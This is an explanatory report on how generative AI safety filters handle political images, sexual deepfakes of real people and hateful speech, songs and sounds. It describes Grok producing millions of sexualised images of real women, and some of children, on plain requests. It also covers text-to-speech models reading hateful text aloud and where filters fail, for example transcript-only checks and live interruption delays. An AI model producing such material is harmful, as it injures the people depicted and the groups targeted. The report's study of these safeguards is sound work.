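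The case for refusing is that realistic images can strengthen false claims. The Center for Countering Digital Hate argues that people are more likely to notice and remember a claim when an image accompanies it. Fakes can appear too late for a campaign to answer them, and chatbots are poor at identifying AI-made images, even their own. Election workers may also be harmed. Norden told Hendrix that about 30% of election officials in the Brennan Center's polls report threats, abuse or harassment because of their work, though the polls don't show how much of this is due to AI images.

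There is less evidence that AI fakes change elections. PolitiFact found that many misleading images and videos in the 2024 campaign were "cheap fakes", edited without AI, and that prominent politicians could spread falsehoods without fake media. The 2026 tests measure what generators will make, not who sees it or how viewers vote. If AI fakes add little to existing deception, blocking them does less good but still hinders satire.

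AI imagery is also now ordinary campaign material. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted more than 220 advertisements with AI-generated material in the 2026 election cycle, most of which didn't tell voters they used AI, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) reports that their subjects ranged from defaced Bibles to upscale dinners. Donald Trump posted an AI image of himself as pope, which Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) cites as a sign of how normal the practice had become. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted AI videos mocking JD Vance a year after signing a law against deceptive election content.

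Joanne Jang of OpenAI has argued that employees of AI companies shouldn't decide what other people may create. The argument has some force here, because a complete ban in popular tools would mainly restrict ordinary users, while a well-funded campaign could hire someone to use an open-weight model. But Greene and colleagues cite research in which most misleading political content on social media came from ordinary users rather than organised influence campaigns. Safeguards in popular products could therefore matter even if determined professionals can avoid them.

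Much of the disagreement depends on whether a generator can separate realism from opinion. Andrew Cuomo's 2025 campaign advertisement showed him driving a subway train and washing a skyscraper's windows, in glossy scenes that few viewers would have taken as real. A rule against political images would block the advertisement even though a rule against deception would allow it. OpenAI's use of cartoons is a workable compromise for scenes of election fraud, because realistic pictures of fraud could easily be used as false evidence. Requiring cartoons would be a poor general rule, because some satire works by looking like the thing it mocks.

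### What even-handed treatment would require

Equal blocking rates for two parties would not show that a filter treats them equally. Suppose supporters of party A and party B each send 1,000 requests, of which 400 of A's and 100 of B's are deceptive. The filter catches 90% of deceptive requests and wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate ones, whoever sends them:

A: (0.90 × 400) + (0.05 × 600) = 390 blocked

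B: (0.90 × 100) + (0.05 × 900) = 135 blocked

The filter blocks A's supporters almost three times as often as B's, although it applies the same standard to both. These numbers are invented, but the situation is plausible. Schneier on Security predicted that one side, the Republicans, would use AI much more than the other side in 2026, and heavier use may bring more violations. To make the two blocking rates match, the filter would have to allow some of A's deceptive requests or block more of B's legitimate ones.

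Greene and colleagues found that OpenAI blocked prompts about Biden more often than prompts about other politicians. But most of the eight politicians were paired with different headlines, so the difference might come from the news stories rather than the name. A better test would send matched requests that differ only in the politician or party, and compare refusals, softening and picture quality. Even matched requests would need some judgement, because a picture of a candidate in court may illustrate a real trial for one politician and an invented one for another.

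Companies have mostly defined even-handedness for text. Anthropic, which doesn't offer an image generator, trains its models to treat different viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. Both Anthropic and OpenAI count refusals to discuss certain political topics against a model in their tests of bias. Bernard questions this because refusing to discuss a subject doesn't obviously favour either side. An image generator that refused to depict any politician would treat all parties equally, but it would also prevent citizens from using it to mock any politician. Tests of political bias therefore need to measure how much legitimate expression a system allows as well as how evenly it allows it.

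Divisive issues without a candidate or a ballot are harder still, because people may disagree about which words and symbols are neutral. For *Prompting Gaza*, a 2026 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Germanò began by sending four image generators 49 prompts about Gaza and the Palestinian context, covering names, symbols, places, organisations and slogans. Drawing also on later rounds of the experiment, Germanò concludes that the four generators differed significantly and that similar requests could receive different treatment. The generators tended to produce symbolic and generic pictures instead of realistic ones that reflected current events.

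A generic picture is less likely to spread a false account of a particular attack, but it can also omit the details that identify a real war. The results don't establish a bias towards either side. Testing for one would require matched requests about Israeli subjects and, ideally, about other wars. Generators might be just as vague about any recent conflict, either because their filters are cautious or because their training data ends before the events.

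## Why do generators still produce sexual images of real people?

An image generator can produce a sexual picture of a real person either because the company permits sexual output and does little to keep real people out of it, or because the company forbids such pictures but its filter fails. The harm to the person in the picture is the same, but a better classifier helps only if the company wants to block the picture. Grok is the best-documented case of a permissive product. OpenAI's image generator shows how much still gets through when a company blocks most sexual requests.

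### Grok's one-click editing feature

Grok was making sexual deepfakes, realistic fakes of real people, months before they caused an international scandal. In August 2025, xAI added a "spicy" mode to Grok's video generator. A reporter for The Verge got topless videos of Taylor Swift on the first try, without asking for nudity, according to RAINN's *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. The reporter noted that Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora had safeguards against nudity and celebrity deepfakes.

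In December, xAI opened image generation and editing to all Grok users. At the end of the month, its owner, Elon Musk, announced that people on the social network X could have Grok edit any image on the site with one click. Grok's own X account published the edited pictures. A stranger could therefore have Grok undress a woman in a photograph posted on X and display the result where she and people who knew her might see it.

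Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, for The New York Times, that requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Many users asked it to undress women, and sometimes children, or to put them in bikinis. Some of the women were famous, while others seemed to be ordinary X users. By 7 January, people were also using Grok to put women in swastika bikinis, according to a timeline by Futurism.

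Staying off X did not protect people. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, told PBS that other people can post and alter a photo of someone without an account. In January, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued for negligence over explicit deepfakes of herself.

Most of these users had no need for filter evasion. They asked for what they wanted in plain language, in public, and Grok complied.

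### How a sample of 20,000 became three million

The most widely quoted measure of the flood comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Center studied the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, when Grok posted about 4.6 million images on X. It took a random sample of 20,000 and used an AI tool to count the photorealistic, sexualised pictures of people. The tool found 12,995. To estimate the total, the Center applied the same share to all the images:

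12,995 / 20,000 = 65.0%

65.0% × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

The 4.62 million is the unrounded total that the Center's published estimates imply. The Center also expressed the result as 190 images a minute, which gives the same total:

190 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 11 days = 3,009,600

The estimate for children used the same method. An AI-assisted search, followed by a manual check that the person was clearly under 18, found 101 sexualised images of children, about 0.5% of the sample. Each sampled image represents about 231 images on X, so the estimated total is 23,338.

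The sample is so large that chance has little effect on the main estimate of three million images, which has a 95% interval of about 30,000 either side. The estimate for children is based on far fewer images, so its interval is proportionally wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Mistakes by the AI tool matter more. The Center reports an F1 score of 95%, which combines the tool's recall with its precision, the share of flagged images that really are sexualised:

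F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall are both 95%, the false alarms and misses cancel out and the total is right. But a tool that caught every sexualised image and had a precision of 90.5% would also score 95%, and the true total would then be about 2.7 million. If precision were 100% and recall 90.5%, the true total would be about 3.3 million.

The definition of "sexualised" affects the figure even more. The Center counted anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, as well as people in sexual positions, so some of the three million may resemble ordinary holiday photos. It didn't have the prompts or the original pictures, so it couldn't determine how many images were edits of real photographs, whether the people in them had consented, or whether an original was already sexual. The figure is therefore not a count of non-consensual deepfakes,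 though it is often repeated as one. It also leaves out anything people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

Other researchers counted differently. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. Their estimate was deliberately conservative and covered only women. According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics looked at images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, mostly from before the peak, and counted people in "minimal attire".

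| Analysis | Period | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised people of any age or sex | 65% |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised women | At least 41% |

An analysis cited in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one day. That is about 112 a minute, well below the Center's average of 190, though that day may not have been typical of the whole period.

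The exact total is therefore uncertain, but even the lowest estimate in the table is 1.8 million images in nine days. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Those videos were probably far more explicit than a typical bikini edit, but they had taken years to accumulate.

### What xAI restricted, and what it left open

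X first responded by limiting Grok's image tools to paying users, on 8 or 9 January (sources differ). This greatly reduced the number of images. But subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images, and Grok's website kept producing explicit images for free, according to Futurism's timeline. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans within days.

On 14 January, X added technical restrictions and said that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The filter seemed to respond to particular garments, although the complaint was that the women had never agreed to the pictures. The limits also didn't apply to Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

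Later that month, 35 US state attorneys general demanded that xAI do more. The Washington State Attorney General acknowledged that the restrictions seemed to have reduced the number of such images, but said the ability to make them was apparently "a feature, not a bug".

In early February, Reuters reported that Grok would still make nude deepfakes. Social Media Today reported that in June WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok's output and found dozens of sexualised images. They included explicit depictions of prominent women, and xAI removed the ones WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). WIRED's count doesn't give a failure rate, because public links don't include the requests that Grok refused. It does show that five months after the first restrictions, xAI was still missing some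 of this material until journalists found it.

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies, including X, SpaceX and SpaceXSI, as xAI is now called. Rankin (2026) describes the allegations in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Virginia says that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards and promoted the spicy mode to attract users. Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. According to the lawsuit, restricting the tool to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable", and the companies were slow to respond when users openly traded ways around the existing limits.

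SpaceXSI replied that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It said it had acted promptly to tighten protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it takes action against their accounts and notifies the police.

No court has ruled on these claims, and both lawsuits rely heavily on press reports. But the company's explanation, that bad actors evaded its filters, doesn't fit January well. It might explain some of the later images, but the January surge came from plain requests that a basic check would have stopped.

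Allowing some sexual content also makes filtering harder. If a product bans all nudity, its filter only has to recognise nudity. SpaceXSI's policy allows erotic images of invented adults but not of real ones, so a filter has to determine whether a realistic face belongs to a real person, which is difficult if that person isn't famous. Edits are easier to filter, because an uploaded photograph of a person is good evidence that the person exists. xAI could have refused every sexual edit of a photograph and still allowed erotica about invented characters.

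### When a strict filter still fails

In OpenAI's September test of Images 2.5, the prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual images had these results:

| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5, Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Images 2.5, Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

OpenAI didn't publish the number of sexual prompts, but all nine percentages are consistent with a set of 193. If so, Sunburst let through one forbidden image, Flare two and Images 2.0 four. These counts are too small to show that the filters have improved. One failure in 193 is consistent with a true failure rate from about 0.1% to 3%.

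This subject depended on blocking more than any other in the test. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but part of the reason is probably that a model can leave the swastika out of a recruiting poster and still draw the poster, while a pornographic request contains hardly anything else to draw once the sex is left out.

The order of the checks may matter too. Explicit requests are usually easy to recognise from their wording, and few have an educational or critical purpose that would complicate the decision to refuse. The filters probably refused many of them before the image model could produce a safe picture. The low share of safe images is therefore weak evidence about what the model would draw if the requests reached it. OpenAI would have to publish the results for each layer to settle this.

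The filters worked well on this set of prompts. If the set had 193 prompts, 173 of them didn't end in a safe image, and only one of those (0.6%) produced a forbidden image. At the 4.7% rate for the whole test, about eight would have. But relying heavily on blocking leaves less protection if the filters fail or if someone runs a similar model without them.

The 0.52% is the failure rate for OpenAI's sexual category, which covers sexual content in general rather than deepfakes in particular. OpenAI put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a miscellaneous category, along with religious satire and attempts to evade the filters. Sunburst's failure rate there was 1.64%. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT would make a sexualised picture of someone's colleague from an uploaded photograph. Such a picture may contain no nudity for a filter to detect.

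Outside testers continue to report that they can get sexual images past the filters of newer models.

### The European ban on nudification apps

On 2 December 2026, the European Union banned AI systems that make sexual images, video or audio of real people without their consent. The banned systems include "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The ban is part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act.

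The rules for companies that supply AI systems divide almost the same way, between permissive products and failing filters. A company breaks the law if its system is intended to make such material. It also breaks the law if the material is a foreseeable outcome that users can reproduce without significant technical changes, and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the full conditions. A user breaks the ban only by using an AI system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so accidental images don't count.

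A general-purpose generator is therefore legal even if its filters sometimes fail. The regulation sets no maximum failure rate. Under the regulation, safeguards should match the state of the art and prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, taking into account how users can be expected to get around them. The measures it lists are much the same as those in OpenAI's safety stack, from cleaning training data to checking output. OpenAI could cite its low failure rate as evidence of compliance, while a company that ignored months of reports would have a weaker case.

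The ban leaves out many of the pictures that made Grok notorious. It covers realistic depictions of sexual activity or intimate parts, and expressly excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. An ordinary bikini edit is therefore outside the ban, even if it humiliates the woman shown. But the list of intimate parts includes exposed buttocks, so some swimwear pictures might still be covered. The Center counted swimwear and explicit images together, so we can't tell what share of its three million images the ban would have covered.

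The ban also exempts cartoonish pictures, medical uses, and edits that don't make an existing intimate image more explicit. A system meant for making nude images of real people may stay on the market only if it can reliably collect and demonstrate their consent. The separate ban on child sexual abuse material has no consent exception, but it allows defences under national law, which can cover authorised safety testing. Researchers can also check, without generating any images, whether a model is able to produce such material.

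Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones, as Jarovsky points out. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000.

Enforcement of the EU's ban on nudification apps has barely begun. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The other site, which operated under Estonian law, seemed to have gone offline. The ten had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. A first-day count is weak evidence of how well the ban will work, but it shows that most operators had not withdrawn voluntarily.

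The EU is also pressing the companies that lead people to these tools. In *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the European Commission announced formal questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about what they do to stop the apps from spreading. This may have more effect than fining operators who are hard to trace, because a site loses much of its audience when people can't find it through searches or advertisements. The Commission's draft guidelines on applying the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

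### American and British law

In the United States, the main federal law is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

The Act covers the publication and removal of images, while the European ban targets the tools that make them. A victim has to know the picture exists before asking for its removal, and by then other people may have copied it. The Act is also based on the assumption that a person makes a picture and then chooses to publish it. On X, Grok's account posted the images users had requested, so people could disagree about who published them.

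Virginia and Oregon are relying on their consumer protection laws instead. Virginia argues that the companies misled the public by claiming to have safeguards that they had not properly put in place. It is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, any profits from the alleged violations, and an order against further ones. The state doesn't have to prove that each picture was illegal, but its case depends on what the companies said about their safeguards. A similar case would be harder to bring against a company that openly offered a nudification tool and promised no safeguards.

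In England and Wales, sharing an intimate deepfake without consent has been an offence since 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence, from early 2026, to create one of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to. A user who asks a chatbot to undress a colleague in a photo can therefore commit a crime even if nobody else receives the picture.

Platforms have separate duties under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January 2026 over Grok's images. It can impose large fines or ask a court to disrupt a service. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

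The British government also announced plans to ban nudification tools themselves. Burton reported doubts in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X* about whether such a ban would cover Grok. A law limited to apps designed to undress people could miss it, since Grok also answers questions and writes computer code. The EU avoided this gap by covering any system that foreseeably produces such images and lacks adequate safeguards.

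## Why is hateful speech, song and sound hard to filter?

Audio filters often transcribe a recording and check the words, as OpenAI did with Sora 2's audio. A transcript leaves out the tone of voice, the speaker's identity and every sound that isn't speech, so a filter that relies on one can miss hatred that a listener would recognise immediately. Filtering also fails in simpler ways: conventional speech generators read hateful text aloud without any check, and hateful songs with clear lyrics have spread widely online.

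### Four kinds of audio generator

A text-to-speech system reads out text the user supplies, so a filter can check the exact words in advance. If the system also clones voices, the provider can check whose voice is in the uploaded sample. A conversational voice model, like the one in ChatGPT, generates its replies as it speaks, so there is no finished script to check. Song generators such as Suno and Udio produce music with vocals from lyrics or a description. Sound-effect generators turn a description into a noise, such as a cheering crowd or a gunshot.

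| Generator | What a filter can check beforehand | What a filter can check in the audio |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech | The text and any voice sample | Words, delivery, resemblance to a real voice |
| Conversational voice model | The user's speech | The reply, while the listener is hearing it |
| Song generator | The lyrics and the style request | Sung words, voice, musical style |
| Sound-effect generator | The description | The noise itself, with no words to transcribe |

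### What a transcript leaves out

*Forgive or forget* (2026), a paper on search systems for audio clips, gives a typical example of transcript checking. One program converts each recording into text, and another, Detoxify, scores the text for toxicity.

A filter that checks only the transcript can miss hate conveyed by a voice or sound. "They work so hard, bless them" reads like a compliment, even if the generated voice says it in a mocking foreign accent. There is also nothing for a text filter to flag in "We only ever wanted peace" when the voice is Hitler's. A transcript is even less use for the monkey noises that some football crowds direct at Black players. Those noises contain no words to transcribe, and they would be harmless in a wildlife film.

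Speech recognition also makes mistakes, and one wrong word can remove the slur that a text filter needed to find.

### Speech generators that read anything aloud

Some text-to-speech systems have no filter for hateful content. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*, gave hateful sentences to five text-to-speech systems. Two were conventional, which means they only convert text into speech. The other three used large language models that can process audio. The English test had 413 harmful comments from YouTube and Reddit, and the Chinese test had 881 from Chinese social media. The researchers tried each sentence ten times.

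| System | English attempts refused | English sentences refused all ten times | Chinese attempts refused | Chinese sentences refused all ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TTS (conventional) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IndexTTS (conventional) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 87.0% | 80.1% | 36.1% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 42.8% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 9.9% | 9.2% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

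The conventional text-to-speech systems never refused. Unlike a chatbot, a small network that only turns text into sound is not trained to refuse requests, so the provider would have to add a separate text filter.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-audio refused most of the English sentences, and its refusals were fairly consistent. If it had refused each attempt independently with a probability of 87%, the share of sentences refused all ten times would have been:

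0.87¹⁰ ≈ 25%

The actual share was 80.1%, so the model reliably recognised most of the sentences as hateful. It read the other 82 or so aloud in about two-thirds of attempts, so someone who tried one of them a few times would probably get a recording.

OpenAI built GPT-4o-mini-tts, a dedicated text-to-speech model, on GPT-4o-mini-audio, but it refused about half as often as GPT-4o-mini-audio in English and never in Chinese. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra training for reading aloud may have weakened the safety training, and that safety training relies more on English examples. Or OpenAI may have wanted a reading tool to refuse less, since an audiobook may include a racist character's lines. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. The models are also a generation old, so the percentages may not apply to current products.

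Models don't seem to refuse harmful requests less often when the requests are spoken. In *VoxSafeBench* (2026), GPT-4o-Audio and every open-weight model tested refused more than 91% of plainly harmful requests, and switching from text to audio made little difference. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of the English requests in writing and 92.1% when they were spoken clearly. Reading a supplied text aloud is a different task, because the user has already written the harmful part and the model only adds a voice.

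### Checking the words and the sound separately

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a filter that checks the transcript and the sound in parallel. A speech recognition model transcribes the words, and a small language model called TextGuard labels the transcript as safe or as one of 15 kinds of risk, including hate. A classifier called SoundGuard works directly on the waveform, the digital record of the sound, and can recognise the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, children's voices, and noises such as gunfire and screams.

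AudioGuard then combines the scores using written rules. A rule against faked political statements might be:

block if (public-figure voice ≥ 0.5) and (misinformation ≥ 0.5)

The fake Biden call from New Hampshire would break this rule if both classifiers worked correctly. Biden's voice reading a weather forecast would not, and neither would the same false message in an unknown voice, unless the company had another rule against it. The company can change the rules without retraining either classifier, but it has to choose the thresholds carefully. In the researchers' own test, AudioGuard classified 83.2% of the speech recordings correctly with both thresholds at 0.5, but only 21.5% with both at 0.1 and 33.2% with both at 0.9.

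The test includes harmless recordings that contain alarming words or noises, such as news reports and sirens in films. The combined result for a speech recording counts as correct only if the system gets both the voice and the content right.

| System | Content right | Voice right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 93.6% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 93.4% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-Audio | 84.6% | 28.9% | 28.9% |

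Gemini 3 judged the words as well as TextGuard did. AudioGuard's advantage came almost entirely from recognising voices, which a transcript leaves out.

The comparison may exaggerate that advantage. Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio had to name the speaker, and only an exact match counted, so a model that declined to identify a real person would have failed. SoundGuard was trained for this task. On four existing audio safety tests, AudioGuard beat its best competitor by only 1 to 6 percentage points.

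Some of the published figures also contradict each other. On a set of recordings from tests of ElevenLabs, SoundGuard's accuracy was 79.0% and the combined system's was 89.0%. The combined system could not have scored higher than SoundGuard if it had to get both the sound and the words right. For recordings without speech, a table gives SoundGuard's accuracy as 87.5%, but the text gives it as 81.5%. The large gap in voice recognition is probably real, but the exact scores are less certain.

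Even if SoundGuard worked perfectly, it would miss the mocking accent in the earlier example. Its labels cover who is speaking and what noises are present, but not contempt, sarcasm or mimicry of an ethnic group. It also has to store a voice profile of everyone it protects, which makes it more practical for public figures such as presidents than for private citizens. Kang and colleagues call for more research on how this kind of detection affects privacy and fairness.

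### Hateful sounds without words

It isn't obvious what "hateful" means for sound effects. *TTA-Bench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines toxic audio as sounds that express aggression, discomfort or socially inappropriate behaviour, even without explicit language. Its categories are hate, violence and self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, and illegal activity.

The researchers wrote 300 prompts, half of them adapted from a set of harmful prompts for image generators, and tried them on ten sound generators, mostly research models from 2023 and 2024. They knew of no ready-made tool for detecting toxicity in the results, so two people listened to each recording and judged it. If the two disagreed, the researchers added listeners until there was a majority.

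Depending on the model, the listeners judged 69.7% to 95.0% of all recordings toxic, and 81.7% to 100% of those generated from hate prompts. These models evidently had little or no effective filtering.

AudioLDM had the lowest overall toxicity rate, but like the weaker video generators, it may simply have failed to make what the prompts asked for. In a separate test with prompts about people making sounds, 75% of its recordings had no voice that software could identify as male or female, which Wang and colleagues attribute to weak speech synthesis. Its toxicity rate was especially low, at 43.3%, for sexual sounds, which presumably depend most on a convincing voice.

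The definition is also much broader than most companies' rules. A scream expresses discomfort, for example, but a sound designer might have a good reason to want one for a horror film. *TTA-Bench* therefore shows that the models will make unpleasant sounds on request, but not how often those sounds would break a typical policy on hate.

SoundGuard, which came out later, can detect some of these noises, including gunfire and violent struggles, but none of its noise categories is for hate. A crowd making monkey noises fits none of them, so for now the best way to catch a request for that sound is probably to check the written description.

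### Checking a conversation while it happens

An image filter can inspect the finished picture before anyone sees it, but a live voice conversation leaves no time for that.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes how the company deals with this in the voice models it launched for ChatGPT in July 2026. GPT-Live can listen and speak at the same time. Safety systems check what the user and the model say during the conversation. If they detect something unsafe, they can redirect the reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support on the screen. In higher-risk cases, they can end the call.

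An interruption can't take back what the listener has already heard. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second. AudioGuard took about 1.4 seconds to check a recording, and with the same delay in a live conversation, a listener would hear:

2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5 words

A slur takes only one. OpenAI doesn't report GPT-Live's delay, which may be shorter. Holding back each sentence until it has been checked would be safer, but would add the pauses that GPT-Live was designed to remove.

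A filter that checks early also has less context. A sentence that begins "The Nazis believed that Jews" could be the start of a history lesson or of propaganda. If the filter interrupts there, it will cut off the lesson, but if it waits for the end, it may let the propaganda through.

OpenAI's published tests don't measure how quickly the live checks interrupt unsafe speech or how often they interrupt harmless speech. For one test, the company chose difficult recordings from users who had agreed to share them, transcribed them, generated replies and graded the replies for safety. The model couldn't respond to the users' tone of voice because transcription had removed it. Another test gave the model actual audio, in the form of synthetic speech. The new models generally did as well as their predecessors or better, and the two small declines in the first test were not statistically significant.

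OpenAI also had testers look for impersonation and for speaker identification, in which the model recognises who is talking. A filter needs to recognise voices to stop impersonation, but a voice assistant that can identify anyone it hears would threaten privacy. A company could limit this problem by letting only the filter, and not the assistant, use voice recognition.

### Songs with obvious lyrics

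Song lyrics should be easier to filter than a live conversation, because a music generator can check the words before producing the audio. Suno's rules ban hate speech and specifically mention race, religion, gender and sexuality. CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors online antisemitism, notes that most AI companies' policies are less specific.

Some AI-generated songs are hateful from their lyrics alone, so the loss of information in transcripts doesn't explain why they weren't blocked. Someone used Suno to make "Boom, Boom, Tel Aviv", which spread across the major social media platforms during Israel's war with Iran in June 2025. The song celebrates the bombing and tells Jews that they brought it on themselves. ADL's *GAI Music Creation Tool Suno Has Been Weaponized to Promote Hate* gives other examples, including a song with the German slogan "Germany for the Germans, foreigners out" and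 another that uses racist stereotypes about Covid-19. What the creators typed isn't public, so Suno may have checked these lyrics and passed them, or the creators may have found a way around its checks.

Language may explain some other cases. TextGuard's training used only English examples, and its F1 score was 0.86 on English speech but 0.68 on German and 0.62 on Dutch. Two of the best-known songs are in those languages. OECD's *AI-Generated Song with Racist Lyrics Sparks Controversy in Germany* (2024) describes a hit that demeans people from immigrant families. A Dutch song against centres for asylum seekers followed in November 2025 and reached first place on Spotify's global viral chart, according to Down's *Three AI-generated songs top Spotify and Billboard charts* (2025).

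The Dutch song is harder to judge than "Boom, Boom, Tel Aviv", because opposing an asylum centre is a political position, and platforms said the song did not break their rules. It later disappeared from Spotify. *Dutch AI-created anti-migrant song vanishes from Spotify after going viral* (Brussels Signal, 2025) reports that the song's anonymous creator blamed hackers and that Spotify did not confirm removing it.

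Platforms can also promote hateful songs by accident. Headphonesty's *Spotify’s Algorithm Keeps Recommending AI Songs With Hateful Lyrics, Users Report* (2026) found an account with about 26,000 monthly listeners that falsely presented its AI songs as archive releases from past decades. Human reviewers can't listen to everything. Every two weeks, Suno produces as much music as Spotify's entire catalogue, according to *AI music has become ‘the Ozempic of the industry’* (Walshe, 2026).

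### Hitler's speeches in English

Voice cloning lets extremists revive old propaganda. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremist movements, found hundreds of videos in which AI had translated Hitler's speeches into English (*Content glorifying Hitler surges online amid growing historical revisionism*, 2024). On TikTok, many of the videos paired 20 to 30 seconds of a speech with music and vague pictures, such as landscapes, which gave image filters little to detect.

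The table compares the reported reach of these speeches with that of the songs and a recording that blames Israel for the 11 September attacks.

| Recording | Reported reach | Source |
|---|---|---|
| German song about immigrants | Over 4.1 million streams | OECD |
| Dutch song about asylum centres | Over 170,000 streams | Brussels Signal |
| Clip blaming Israel for 11 September | Over 50 million views for the first 50 TikTok posts | CyberWell |
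| Hitler's 1935 speech at the Krupp factory, one post on X | 7.9 million views | ISD |
| Seven videos of Hitler's speeches on YouTube | 6.9 million views in total | ISD |
| One Instagram video with a Hitler speech | 4.9 million views | ISD |

Views and streams don't measure how many people listened to the end or agreed. Chart positions can also be misleading, since the Dutch song topped a global viral chart with fewer streams than many ordinary hits. Unlike the songs, the 11 September clip spread through nearly 60,000 TikTok videos to which users had added it, often with footage from children's games such as Minecraft and Roblox. A filter that checked only the images in those videos would have detected the game footage and missed the audio.

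ISD also reported more than 50 million views for pro-Hitler content in 2024, but that total includes posts without AI audio. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, wrongly attributes the whole figure to AI-generated speeches.

GNET argues that platforms mostly look for images and symbols and leave synthetic speech largely undetected. That is probably part of the explanation, but some of the Instagram videos stayed online even though their captions said they contained Hitler's speeches, so Instagram could have identified them without analysing the audio. Platforms also make exceptions for educational material, and a YouTube video of a 1922 speech carried an educational disclaimer. It had 1.2 million views, and more than half of its comments seemed to praise the speech.

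A voice checker like SoundGuard could help if its library included Hitler's voice, but it would also flag history documentaries. Voice-cloning companies are better placed than platforms because they can refuse to clone the voice. ElevenLabs introduced consent checks and account monitoring after 4chan users cloned public figures' voices in January 2023 and had them read from *Mein Kampf*. A strict consent rule should exclude Hitler's voice, since a dead person can't consent. But according to GNET, extremists were still using ElevenLabs' tools in October 2025.

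Other groups have adopted the technique. 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* (2026) describes a video in which the group's dead leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi appears to give speeches. According to Counter Extremism Project's *Extremists are using AI voice cloning to supercharge propaganda* (2025), extremists have also produced an AI-narrated audiobook of *Siege*, a book that several violent neo-Nazi groups require members to read. An audiobook of a known text should be easy to recognise from its transcript, unlike a short clip with mild wording.

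Platforms often remove these recordings late, and copies can reappear. They eventually took down 87.3% of the posts in CyberWell's dataset that glorified or called for violence against Jews, but many had already attracted large audiences. TikTok removed one Hitler video after 548,000 views, and GNET found a new copy from 21 October 2025. YouTube removed several of the speeches that month after people reported them, but the 1935 speech was still on X.

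## How can text, image and audio outputs contradict one another?

A system can apply its rules, or express its knowledge, differently in text, images and audio, even if the rules are the same for all three. This is called cross-modal inconsistency.

A chatbot might refuse to write a joke about how stupid people from the next town are, then draw a cartoon that makes the same joke. Similarly, the Brennan Center's testers found that chatbots denied election fraud in text, while image tools illustrated it on request.

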